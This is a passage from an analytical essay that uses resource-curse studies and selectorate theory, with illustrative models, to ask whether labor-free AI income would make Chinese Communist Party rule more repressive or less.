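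In a footnote to the same article, he reported that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he gave each country its own baseline, so that the equation compared each country only with its own past.

### Was oil the cause?

A country's own baseline matters because countries differ in lasting ways that are hard to measure. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an absolute monarchy even without oil. Causation can also run backward, since a bad government may make a country look oil-dependent by scaring off every other industry.

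In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800 to 2006. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. They also examined 53 countries individually that had relied heavily on resources. In 45 of them, resources seemed to have done no political harm or even some good. At most eight fitted the resource curse, the disputed tendency of resource-rich countries to be less democratic or to develop less well.

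Andersen and Ross (2014) reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and disputed its interpretation. Most of those two centuries provide little evidence about the effects of oil income. Mexico became the first country to produce at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, in 1918, and only four countries did so in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s, mostly between 1973 and 1976.

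If oil strengthens rulers by giving them money, its effect should appear only after governments took control of oil income in the 1970s, and it does. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and about five times as often as countries producing over $500 of oil per person. The effect remained when Andersen and Ross gave each country its own baseline.

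They also object to judging oil's effects by looking only at countries that have it. Many of the 53 oil countries became more democratic, but countries without oil democratized more, so oil may still have held the 53 back. China would suffer the same kind of loss if AI income kept it from democratizing as South Korea and Taiwan did.

Their explanation for the 1970s is persuasive, but others are possible. Much of Latin America and eastern Europe became democratic after the late 1970s, for reasons that had little to do with oil. Perhaps oil could always hold back democracy but made no difference until other countries began to democratize. The takeovers also bear on who would keep China's AI profits. The old oil companies lost control within about a decade despite the backing of powerful home governments, and Chinese AI companies have no such backing against the party.

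Latin America is the main exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil. His explanation is that wealthy families resist democracy because poor voters may tax them, and they resist less when oil can pay for schools and pensions. This probably would not carry over to China. The fortunes Dunning had in mind came from land and businesses outside the oil industry, whereas in an AI economy the AI companies would be the obvious thing for voters to tax. Under democracy, the party's leaders would also lose control of the state, and public pensions could not make up for that loss.

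In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the research, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This is a narrower claim than he made in 2001, and it is the one relevant to China.

### The press

Oil may also change how a regime treats people while it lasts, including what it lets them read.

Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009), in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media*, ask why some dictators tolerate free media, which can help people turn against them. They argue that a dictator cannot see what his own officials are doing. For example, a mayor who steals the road budget will report that the road is finished. If local reporters can publish pictures of the unfinished road, the dictator learns the truth and can dismiss the mayor, which warns other mayors.

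How much an authoritarian ruler gains from a free press depends on where his income comes from. If it comes from farms and factories, bad officials reduce it a great deal, so he may put up with some criticism in order to catch them. If it comes from oil wells, he gets paid even when officials neglect the roads, and he would lose more if he lost power. He therefore gains less from a free press and has more to fear from it.

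Egorov and colleagues tested this with data on many countries over time, giving each country its own baseline. The press was less free where there was more oil, and the difference was especially large outside democracies. The result is more useful for understanding China than most because it concerns how dictatorships differ from one another.

The party-state has used the press to monitor local officials. From the 1990s, Chinese newspapers and a popular state television program exposed corruption among them with the approval of leaders in Beijing, who called this "supervision by public opinion". Those leaders had reason to want such reporting, because local officials could hide serious problems. In 2003, for example, local officials concealed the SARS outbreak in its early weeks, and it spread. Under Xi this kind of reporting has shrunk a great deal, well before any AI windfall, so factors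 other than money must also affect how much of it the party allows.

AI could remove the party's need for reporters in two ways. Income from AI, like income from oil, would mean Beijing lost less when a county was badly run. Unlike oil, AI could also let Beijing check on the county without reporters, by comparing invoices, satellite pictures and residents' complaints. In this respect, AI wealth that needs no workers should harden party rule more than oil hardened authoritarian rule elsewhere, provided the systems report accurately and officials do not learn to deceive them.

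### Killing, torture and prison

The most direct evidence on abuses of personal safety comes from DeMeritt and Young (2013), *A political economy of human rights*. They assume that repression costs a ruler money, because people in prison pay no taxes and people who watch their neighbors disappear become less willing to pay. They expect a ruler with oil to repress more because he loses less in both ways.

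The study compared repression in 141 countries from 1977 to 1999 on a scale from 0 to 8 (the worst) that combines state killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. It counted a country as an oil exporter if fuel brought in more than a third of its export earnings. The comparison accounted for how democratic and rich each country was, whether it was at war, how much violent opposition its government faced and how repressive it had been the year before.

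Being an oil exporter raised the chance of a score of 4 or worse by about 10 percentage points. Most of that increase was in scores of exactly 4, and the effect was very small at the harshest levels. Exporters had more of all four abuses. When DeMeritt and Young instead used oil and gas income per person, higher income was associated with more killing and torture, but not clearly with more political imprisonment or disappearances.

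The finding for oil exporters held up in nearly every check, including one that allowed for the Middle East being more repressive than other regions. The finding for income per person was weaker, and in that check it remained significant on only one of three measures of repression. The main comparison also does not give each country its own baseline, so some lasting difference between oil exporters and other countries, besides oil, could explain part of the result.

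The explanation fits China less well than the finding does. Jailing the worker in the earlier example for a year would cost the state about 28,000 yuan in revenue. Jailing a million such workers for a year would cost it 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of 1 percent of what it collects. Most employees also can't refuse to pay in protest, because their employers deduct the money. Lost taxes can hardly be what keeps the party from jailing more people now, so replacing those taxes with AI income would not change much.

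Controls that stop a whole city from working reduce its output. When the government locked down Shanghai in the spring of 2022, the city's output that quarter was nearly 14 percent lower than a year earlier. A party that lived on AI income could keep 25 million people indoors and lose far less. AI income might therefore lead mainly to more measures that cover everyone, such as curfews and travel bans, with little change in the number of political prisoners.

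DeMeritt and Young also note that harsh repression can provoke more resistance later, a risk that oil does not remove. They suggest that this is why oil states tend toward moderate abuse and not the worst kind. AI policing could remove that risk, though it would also leave less resistance to put down. Their data weakly support the security argument. Leaders more likely to lose office tended to repress more, but the link was statistically significant in only two of six versions of the test.

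### When the regime was authoritarian first

Oil could keep a dictatorship in power by preventing democracy or by preventing another dictatorship from replacing it. In *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival*, Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) examined these two effects separately, using data on 114 countries from 1947 to 2007. In an average year, 2.2 percent of the dictatorships gave way to democracy and 2.4 percent to a new dictatorship, for example after a coup.

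When a dictatorship's oil income rose above its own long-run average, the risk that another dictatorship would replace it fell. A typical rise (one standard deviation) cut that risk by about a third, which would take it from 2.4 percent a year to roughly 1.6. The chance of democracy did not change measurably, even in the years after 1979 alone, which is a problem for Andersen and Ross's argument. Countries that had a lot of oil throughout did become democratic less often, but here again the reason may be other lasting differences between these countries and the rest.

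Wright and colleagues also found that dictatorships spent more on their armed forces as oil income rose, and they suggest that this may deter coups. On this evidence, oil income protects dictatorships more against generals and rival factions than against mass protest. If AI wealth had the same effect in China, party rule would be harder to end from inside the regime, while citizens would be in much the same position as before. The party has not lost power since 1949, though, so China provides no example of what a higher or lower risk would look like.

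The effect of resource income also seems to depend on how autocratic a dictatorship already is. In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied what happened when the world price of a country's main export rose. This is a cleaner test than comparing oil countries with others, because few countries can move world prices and none can choose their natural resources. They used a standard index called Polity, which scores governments from −10, the most autocratic, to +10.

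One study found that windfalls had no effect on democracies, made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic, and changed almost nothing in deeply entrenched ones. Kazakhstan is one of its examples of a moderately entrenched autocracy. Oil prices doubled in the three years before 2002, when the president introduced strict new rules for political parties and jailed two opposition leaders. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight, and the country's democracy score fell from −4 to −6. Saudi Arabia, already at the bottom of the scale, stayed there whatever the oil price.

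They explain the pattern with a simple model. In each period, rulers divide resource income *A* between their own consumption and spending *B* on staying in power, through vote-buying or violence. A challenger may then try to replace them and succeeds with probability *p*(*B*), which falls as *B* rises. A larger *A* gives the rulers more to spend and more to lose, so they raise *B*. But each further increase in *B* lowers the challenger's chance of success by less than the one before, so a windfall hardly changes the behavior of rulers who already spend heavily on staying in power.

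China's score on the Polity index has been −7 since the 1970s. If that score means the regime is deeply entrenched, this result is the best evidence in the oil research against the hardening argument, because it suggests that a regime like China's would go on much as before. There are two reasons to doubt that reading.

The index measures how leaders gain office, what limits their power and how openly people can compete for it, but not how many people the state imprisons. China's score stayed at −7 while the authorities detained perhaps a million people in Xinjiang and after the legislature removed Xi's term limit. A regime can become much harsher without its score changing, so "no effect" among the most closed regimes may partly mean that the index no longer registered changes in them.

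The other problem is that oil gives rulers more money to spend on the same soldiers and informants, whereas AI would change what the money buys. In the model, this would change *p*(*B*) itself. A ruler who would be no safer with another thousand police might be much safer with another thousand cameras monitored by AI systems.

The Soviet Union is probably the oil state most like China. It was a Communist party-state that had industrialized before its oil boom in the 1970s. High prices helped it buy foreign grain and put off economic reform. The oil price fell by more than half in 1986, and the state collapsed five years later. Historians disagree about how much the fall in price contributed, but oil money clearly did not make the party safe, and AI income could fall as suddenly as oil income did.

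Iran's monarchy fell in 1979 despite its enormous oil income, much of which it had spent on the army. In *Curving the Resource Curse*, Pinckney (2020) argues that oil should make mass participation, splits among the elite and defections by soldiers less likely, all of which help nonviolent movements win. In Iran millions of people marched anyway, and in February 1979 the generals declared the army neutral. The oil workers had gone on strike in the autumn of 1978, cutting production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a fraction of that. There were only a few tens of thousands of them, but the shah's income depended on their work. The engineers who keep China's data centers running might one day be able to cut off the state's AI income in the same way, unless AI systems had taken over that work too.

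## How a ruler with labor-free revenue chooses between sharing and repression

The oil studies mostly measure what happened to rulers whose income required the work of few citizens. Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain how such a ruler decides whom to pay and whom to silence. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists presented it in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the danger of revolt to the theory. Their reasoning applies to any revenue that hardly depends on citizens' work, whether it comes from oil or AI.

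### Whom a ruler has to please

The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in power, and after that to control as much money as possible. They need other people's support to do this. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the ruler and could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep. In a country that elects its president directly, the selectorate is all adult citizens and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a military junta, the winning coalition may be a dozen officers.

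Rulers can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean air or a free press, which benefit everyone, including people outside the winning coalition. They can also hand out private goods, such as villas and government contracts, which only the coalition receives. A ruler can afford villas for a dozen officers but not for 50 million voters, so rulers with large coalitions rely mainly on public goods.

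A small coalition also lets the ruler keep more of the money. Suppose the winning coalition has 10 members and 1,000 people could belong to one. To get some of the ten to defect, a challenger can offer them more than they get now. But once he is in power, he will replace many of those who helped him with people he likes or trusts more, so a defector has the same 10 in 1,000 chance of a lasting place as anyone else. The current ruler has already picked her favorites, so the ten can expect their rewards to continue, and they stay loyal for less than the challenger offers.

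A ruler's advantage in keeping supporters, the loyalty norm, is weaker if a defector has a good chance of a place in the next coalition, or if most rewards are public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they are in the coalition. Both conditions hold in democracies, whose leaders stay in office only about half as long as autocrats.

### The budget

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the ruler's budget as

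*R* + *N*·*t*·*f*(*g*) ≥ *p*·*g* + *W*·*z*.

The left side is revenue, the right side is spending, and the ruler keeps the difference.

- *R* is free resources, government revenue that hardly depends on citizens' work, such as oil income and foreign aid.
- *N* is the number of residents who pay tax, and *t* is the tax rate.
- *g* is the amount of public goods, and *p* is the price of one unit of them.
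- *f*(*g*) is what each resident produces. It rises with *g*, because healthy, informed and mobile people get more done, but each extra unit of public goods adds less than the one before.
- *W* is the number of people in the winning coalition, and *z* is the amount of private goods each of them gets, at a price of 1 per unit.

*Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, a later paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, describes *R* as "essentially labor-free resources". Any revenue the party-state collected from AI wealth that needs no workers would be part of *R*. Full automation would also flatten *f*(*g*), because better schools for people who no longer work would not raise output. Oil adds to *R* but can leave farmers and shopkeepers as productive as before, so AI could change a ruler's incentives more than oil does.

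An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the second change matters. A unit of public goods costs 10, two people make up the winning coalition, and each unit of public goods returns 6 in tax by making citizens more productive. The calculation uses the paper's first-order condition, which gives the cheapest mix of goods that keeps the coalition loyal. With square-root utilities, where each further unit of a good pleases people less than the last, that condition becomes

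*z* = ((*p* − *m*) / *W*)² × *g*,

where *m* is the tax that an extra unit of public goods brings in.

| | Citizens' work yields tax (*m* = 6) | Citizens' work yields no tax (*m* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of a unit of public goods | 4 | 10 |
| Private goods for each supporter (*z*) | 4*g* | 25*g* |
| Spending on public goods | 10*g* | 10*g* |
| Spending on private goods | 8*g* | 50*g* |
| Public goods' share of spending | 56% | 17% |

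A ruler who spent 100 before would now have to spend 333 for citizens to receive the same amount of public goods. His income from sources other than their work would have to rise fivefold, because taxes used to bring back a third of what he spent. But AI might well make a state that much richer, so a smaller share could still give citizens more.

The size of the coalition matters a great deal. With 20 supporters instead of 2, public goods would fall only from 93 to 67 percent of spending. The loyalty norm also becomes stronger as private goods replace public ones. If supporters care half as much about next year as about this one, and almost none of them would find a place under a new ruler, the current ruler can keep them by spending as little as 36 percent of what a challenger could offer in the first column, and 30 percent in the second.

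### The danger of revolt

In the 2003 version of the theory, people outside the selectorate could do nothing to a ruler except work less. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's extension lets them rebel. They will do so if the chance of success, multiplied by what they would gain, exceeds the cost. A ruler who wants to prevent this has to satisfy the revolt constraint:

*q*(*g*) × (*B* − *V*) ≤ *k*.

Here *q*(*g*) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *B* is how well off citizens expect to be afterward, *V* is how well off they expect to be under the present ruler, and *k* is what they lose by taking part.

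Public goods affect both terms on the left. They improve life under the present ruler, so people have less to gain from revolt. But some are coordination goods, such as free speech, free assembly and a free press, which help people organize and so raise the chance that a revolt succeeds.

The 2008 paper gives a numerical example with 10,000 residents and a cost of revolt of 7. The table shows three cases calculated from the example's assumptions.

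| Public goods | Chance of success | Gain from success | Chance × gain | Do people revolt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 35% | 20 | 7 | No |
| 350 | 79% | 13 | 10 | Yes |
| 465 | 96% | 7 | 7 | No |

When a ruler provides 350 units of public goods, people have enough freedom to organize and enough reason to want a different government. He can cut public goods to 233, which leaves people unhappy but unable to do much about it, or raise them to 465, so that people could easily overthrow him but would gain too little to try. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these responses contraction and expansion.

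A ruler who depends on taxes loses revenue when he cuts public goods, because people who can't communicate or travel freely produce less. Providing more public goods raises production and tax revenue, but it weakens the loyalty norm. The ruler must also satisfy both supporters who want private goods and a public that wants public ones. If he enlarges the winning coalition, the same public goods satisfy both groups. According to the theory, this is how a dictatorship that needs taxes can become a democracy.

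Free resources, such as oil revenue, give a ruler two reasons to cut coordination goods, which are things like newspapers that help people organize. He loses little revenue when he cuts them, because he lives on the free resources. Those resources also make revolt more attractive, because a democratic government would spend the money on everyone, so he has to cut coordination goods further to keep people from trying.

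The Chinese government has already used contraction where it cost little. After deadly riots in Ürümqi in July 2009, it cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. Xinjiang produced only a little over 1 percent of China's GDP. The same shutdown in Guangdong, which produced about a tenth, would have cost the state far more. AI income would lower the cost of such shutdowns and of lockdowns like Shanghai's.

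However, the paper's own example suggests that rulers with small coalitions may choose contraction even without free resources. In that example, taxes supply about 99 percent of the ruler's revenue, yet the ruler still prefers contraction if the winning coalition has fewer than 494 people, about 5 percent of the population. More free resources usually raise that cutoff in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, but China's ruling group is already far below 5 percent of the population. For China, then, AI income might lead to deeper cuts in freedom when unrest grows, rather than a switch from concessions to repression.

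Contraction also makes it easier for a ruler to shrink the coalition. Supporters normally resist purges because any of them might be next. On July 22, 1979, six days after taking over Iraq's presidency, Saddam Hussein told a meeting of leading officials about an alleged plot and read out the names of 68 participants. Armed guards removed them, the officials who remained cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of those named. Survivors gain more from a purge when the ruler has replaced public goods with private ones, so on average supporters resist less. Party rule could therefore harden in two senses at once, with less freedom for citizens and a narrower ruling group.

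### What happened in countries with free resources

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the extension on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index of coordination goods combined a civil liberties score, radios per person, the number of large general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They then examined how oil exports and foreign aid were related to the index five years later, controlling for its starting level, income and population.

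The threat of revolt was measured as the change over five years in the number of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions. In the smallest coalitions, when these events were increasing, oil or aid worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in coordination goods. In large coalitions, oil or aid made no difference.

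| Smallest coalitions | Unrest rising | Unrest falling |
|---|---|---|
| Observations in the whole sample | 1,258 | 509 |
| Change in the index for oil exports worth 1% of GDP | −0.010 (significant) | −0.014 (significant) |
| Change in the index for aid worth 1% of GDP | −0.012 (significant) | −0.002 (not significant) |
| Joint test of oil and aid | Significant | Not significant (*p* = 0.106) |

They conclude that free resources matter mainly under threat, and the joint test supports them, but the results for oil and aid differ. Oil's estimated effect was at least as large when unrest was falling, and it remained significant even in that smaller sample. With a standard democracy score in place of coalition size, oil's effect was nearly twice as large when unrest was falling. This weakens both the claim that free resources harden rule only when a ruler feels threatened and the security argument.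 It does not refute the security argument, because a country that went from twenty riots to ten counts as having falling unrest, and its ruler may still have been afraid.

These figures need adjusting for China. A civilian government earns one of the four points in the coalition measure, so China is not in the smallest category, and the estimated effect of oil is at least a quarter smaller in the categories above that. The index is also flawed because general strikes count both as a sign of threat and as a sign of freedom. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results using civil liberties alone, which suggests that the flaw did not produce the finding.

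They also looked at whether the winning coalition grew or shrank, using data from 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. When unrest was rising, oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP reduced the expected size of a small coalition by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a small change because the scale moves in steps of 0.25. When unrest was falling, the effect on coalition size was not significant, although the effect on the democracy score was.

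In the later paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how long individual leaders stayed in office. Non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cut a small-coalition leader's risk of losing power by about half, while oil worth the same amount cut it by about 20 percent. The oil figure is the better guide to AI income, because non-tax revenue is measured as government spending minus taxes and so can include borrowing from household savings, which depend on people's work. But the oil result is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant once they also included aid.

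They found that in countries with small coalitions, rising protest usually led to a larger coalition if there were no free resources, and to a smaller one if oil was plentiful. For the smallest coalitions, they estimate that the switch comes when oil exports reach about 6 percent of GDP, much less than the 42 percent that AI income would need to reach in the earlier example based on Luciani's threshold. If AI income worked like oil, the party could therefore start to respond to protest by shrinking its coalition long before China became a rentier state.

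The paper also tested whether coordination goods are dangerous to rulers. Under rulers with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised the level of protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, such as from "not free" to "partially free", had a slightly larger effect. Levels of torture, killing and political imprisonment had no clear effect on how long leaders stayed in power. Keeping people uninformed may therefore help a ruler stay in power more than physical repression does.

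Most rulers have more to fear from insiders than from the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and coup separately. They found that leaders tend to enlarge the winning coalition when the public is the greater threat and shrink it when insiders are. If AI made the public less dangerous to Xi but his generals no less dangerous, this pattern suggests he would shrink his coalition.

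### A dispute over the statistics

The 2003 book's broader claim, that coalition size explains most of what people credit to democracy, rests on weaker evidence. Coalition size and democracy are correlated at about 0.8 in the book's data, so their effects are hard to tell apart.

The book tried to control for democracy by first using coalition size to predict each country's democracy score, then controlling only for the part of the score that this prediction missed. Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that this method attributes everything the two measures share to coalition size, just as if the book had not controlled for democracy. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 estimates lost significance or changed sign, and 64 of the 70 turned out to have been too large. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added nearly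 13.5 years to life expectancy, more than four times the corrected figure.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), the theory's four originators accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests. Coalition size was statistically significant in the expected direction for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, it also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

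Whether democracies provide more public goods because of their large coalitions or for other reasons matters little for China, which is not a democracy. The more relevant question is whether free resources make undemocratic rulers behave worse, and the 2008 results on oil and coordination goods look similar when a democracy score replaces coalition size. But the dispute does give us less reason to trust predictions about how a somewhat larger or smaller ruling group would change Chinese policy.

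### Who keeps China's ruler in power

Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, trace the idea of a selectorate to Susan Shirk's 1993 study of China's economic reforms. Shirk gave the Central Committee an important role because its members elect the top leaders, who control those members' careers. The political scientist Dali Yang objected that she had neglected the army and the retired party elders.

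Nobody outside the leadership knows how many people Xi must keep on his side. They probably include the Politburo, senior commanders and the heads of the security services, and perhaps the party chiefs of the largest provinces. That group would number between a few dozen and a few hundred people.

The selectorate is even harder to identify, and the loyalty norm depends on it. If it consists of the party's 100 million members and the winning coalition has 200, a defector has about a one in 500,000 chance of a lasting place under a new leader, so Xi should be able to keep his supporters loyal while sharing little. But the selectorate may consist of only the 200 or so full members of the Central Committee, with Xi needing a majority of them. The chance is then about one in two, the same as in an elected presidency, and he should have to share much more.

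*The Logic of Political Survival* avoids this problem by using rough measures that are available for every country. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a later review of the theory, doubts that the theory's two key concepts are useful in countries without effective formal rules for changing leaders. That doubt applies to China, where the party's internal elections are largely a formality.

Other research disputes the theory's claim that a small coalition is safest. A policy brief from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy, reports that regimes with larger and more diverse groups of supporters last longer, and that regimes with narrow support are more exposed to coups. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that a few insiders restrain a dictator better than many do, because large groups struggle to coordinate. If both are right, a leader who narrowed the ruling group might make rivals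 more dangerous and shorten the party's rule.

On any of these counts, ordinary workers are outside the winning coalition. In the model, they matter to Xi only because they pay taxes and might revolt.

### Why China is not North Korea

Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that if selectorate theory were right, every Communist country should look like North Korea, with a narrow elite that represses people and does little for them. China, Vietnam and North Korea had identical coalition and selectorate scores in nearly all the years covered, yet China and Vietnam grew quickly while North Korea stayed poor. In China, the same party presided over a catastrophic famine under Mao and an economic boom after 1978, with little change in the number of people at the top.

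Gallagher and Hanson think that who supports a ruler matters more than how many do. Selectorate theory assumes that all members of the selectorate want the same things, so supporters are interchangeable. Deng Xiaoping gave provincial officials a stake in reform by letting provinces keep more revenue. The party then judged local officials largely by economic growth and foreign investment, which gave them reason to support further reform. More members of the ruling group came to want markets, though the group's size hardly changed.

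This explains the reforms well, but their success also depended on workers. Officials could earn promotion through growth because Chinese workers made goods that foreigners would buy. If growth came from automated factories that employed almost nobody, officials could still earn those promotions. Companies that build data centers and power plants might also gain influence over policy, and their interests would differ from those of officials who had to find jobs for a city.

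The comparison with North Korea is weaker evidence against the part of the theory about free resources. If each unit of public goods in the earlier illustration returned 9 in tax instead of 6, a ruler with only two supporters would put 95 percent of his spending into public goods. A ruler with a small coalition may therefore still provide good schools and roads, as long as they make citizens productive enough to pay for them through taxes.

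South Korea and Taiwan, which Gallagher and Hanson also use as counterexamples, largely fit this explanation. They had few natural resources and dangerous neighbors, so their rulers had to build up industry and educate people. The fit is imperfect because both countries at first received a great deal of American aid, which counts as a free resource under the theory. But if small ruling groups in East Asia did so much for their people because they needed productive workers, the region's success is no reason to expect rulers to do as much once AI does the work.

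### Welfare without liberty

Gallagher and Hanson's other main objection is harder to answer. The model treats public goods as a single quantity, *g*, so a ruler who builds more clinics must also allow a freer press, but China's rulers have built more clinics without allowing a freer press.

Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million workers, who had been among the most privileged in the country. Many observers expected an uprising. Workers did strike and demonstrate, but their protests rarely spread beyond one workplace and never across regions. The authorities often paid strikers their back wages and pensions and jailed the organizers. The state also expanded unemployment insurance and a minimum income program for city residents.

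Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs described this strategy in a 2005 article. They argued that governments such as China's supply roads and basic education but hold back the goods that help opponents organize. In a footnote to the 2008 paper, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also report that measures of health depended on free resources much less than civil liberties did. Their data therefore suggest that oil reduced rulers' willingness to allow freedom more than their willingness to keep people healthy.

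The revolt table shows what a ruler gains if he can limit people's ability to organize without lowering their living standards. With 350 units of public goods, a revolt had a 79 percent chance of success and would have gained people 13 if it succeeded, so the expected gain of about 10 exceeded the cost of 7. Suppose the ruler keeps living standards the same but censors the press and bans meetings until the chance of success falls to 35 percent. The expected gain is then less than 5, so people don't revolt.

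The party now has an economic reason to permit some coordination goods, since businesses need reliable news and open communication. If AI income meant that people's work hardly mattered, the party would lose much of that reason but still have a political reason to restrict those goods. AI wealth would also make control of the state more valuable. If it doubled what people would gain from a revolt, from 13 to 26, the ruler would have to keep a revolt's chance of success below 27 percent instead of 54. As long as revolt remains possible, the model therefore supports the part of the hardening argument that predicts more repression.

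The prediction that the party would share less is much less certain. Schools and clinics would no longer pay for themselves through taxes, but they could still keep people content enough not to revolt. How much the party spent on them would depend on whether keeping people content cost less than controlling them. With the paper's numbers, if control alone pushed the chance of a successful revolt below about 14 percent, the ruler could give citizens nothing and they still would not rebel.

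## Why a ruler who cannot be overthrown might repress less

Citizens who could never win a revolt would gain nothing by threatening one, but a ruler who knew a revolt would fail would also have little reason to silence them. This is the core of the security argument, though even in the 2025 essay that applies it to the party, the prediction of some loosening is tentative.

### What makes a joke dangerous

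People in a dictatorship hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many others would join a protest, and few want to go first. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, explains that people can organize protests only if they expect enough others to turn out. A joke about Xi Jinping with a million likes changes that expectation, so censors delete it even though the man who posted it is no threat to the party by himself.

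As Boix notes, a ruler can't tell sincere supporters from people who will desert him as soon as it looks safe. He also doesn't know which joke will start unrest, so he has reason to suppress them all.

A ruler who can be overthrown also finds it hard to ease repression only a little. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Democratization or Repression*, argue that people may take small concessions as a sign of weakness and demand more. A threatened elite may therefore have to choose between repression and full democracy.

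Now suppose nobody could overthrow the party, and everybody knew this and knew that everybody else did too. The joke would still show people how many others dislike Xi, but it would give them no reason to march. Small concessions would be safe because the party could ignore any demands that followed. The party could leave people's opinions alone and forbid only violence, which its drones could stop on the spot.

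The party might even gain from letting people speak openly. According to Boix, the Chinese state already studies social media to learn what people are unhappy about and adjusts policy in response. But frightened people lie or say nothing. A party that wanted to know whether a new hospital worked would learn more if people could criticize it without getting into trouble.

The party could repress less without becoming kinder, but it would need more security than drones alone could provide. The opponents of Iran's monarchy mostly marched and went on strike, and the monarchy fell once its generals declared the army neutral. If AI did most of the work, strikes would be much less dangerous to the party, but it would still have to be safe from its own generals.

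### Would abundance leave less to fight over?

The argument is also partly economic. If AI made goods plentiful, the party could keep people comfortable at little cost, and they might then not care much about anything else.

Boix offers some support for this, though his evidence comes from democracies. He counts 69 democracies that became dictatorships between 1800 and 2007, none with an income above $10,000 per person. His reasons include that the rich mind taxes less as they get richer, and that ending mass poverty removed a main source of riots and revolutions. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) suggests that automated autocracies might be especially stable if they provided basic services, as the Gulf states do, because the public would support them.

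Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. On that assumption, a ruler with 10,000 who gives away 100 to keep the public content loses only about a tenth as much satisfaction as a ruler with 1,000 who gives away the same sum.

Growth doesn't necessarily give people less to fight over. A citizen who has 10 and could get 30 under a new government would gain as much satisfaction as one who has 100 and could get 300, because both would triple what they have. Growth makes revolt less attractive only if the party shares enough to narrow the proportional gap between what people have and what they could have.

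Boix's explanation also fits Communist Party leaders badly. Rich people in a democracy can accept losing an election because it usually costs them only some tax. Party leaders who were removed from power might lose their careers, fortunes and perhaps their freedom, and economic growth would not make those losses small.

### Security in the selectorate model

In selectorate theory, people never revolt if they have no chance of overthrowing the ruler, whatever he does. He therefore no longer has to restrict coordination goods, such as a free press, more than he would like.

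But AI would lower that preferred level, because public goods cost the ruler more once people's work yields no tax. In the earlier example with two essential supporters, each unit of public goods costs 10 and brings back 6 in tax. Suppose the cheapest mix of public and private goods that keeps the supporters loyal contains 100 units of public goods. Without that tax, the cheapest mix that satisfies them equally well contains only 25 units.

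These effects work against each other. Suppose the ruler, now secure, would choose to provide 25 units of public goods. If fear of revolt had made him limit them to 10, people would get more than before, but if it had made him limit them to 60, they would get less. The security argument is therefore strongest for rulers whom fear has already made very repressive. The party may be such a ruler in its treatment of the press.

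A richer state could raise the preferred level again, because rivals could offer the ruler's supporters more and he would have to match them. If he had to make his supporters twice as satisfied, the 25 units would become 100.

The ruler may still want almost no press freedom, though, however rich the state is. The model assumes that he provides some public goods because his supporters enjoy them too. But senior Chinese officials don't need a free press to find out what is happening, because Xinhua's journalists write them confidential reports on matters that the public never reads about.

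### A rule for when to repress

The model leaves out what it costs to repress a particular act, such as a post or a march. A simple rule can add this. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. The party represses an act if

*c* < *qL* + *m*.

- *c* is the cost of repressing the act.
- *q* is the chance that the act leads to the party's overthrow if the party leaves it alone.
- *L* is what the party would lose if it fell.
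- *m* is the value that leaders place on suppressing the act for its own sake. It has nothing to do with taxes here.

| Situation | *q* | *L* | *m* | *qL* + *m* | *c* | Does the party repress the act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The party fears revolt | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| It is safe, and repression is cheaper | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 50 | No |
| It is safe, and repression costs almost nothing | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
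| It is safe but dislikes the act | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 60 | 70 | 50 | Yes |
| It is safe, but power is worth ten times as much | 0.00001 | 10,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 | Yes |

The security argument is based only on *q*. In the table, the party becomes a hundred times safer but tolerates the act in only one of the four cases that follow.

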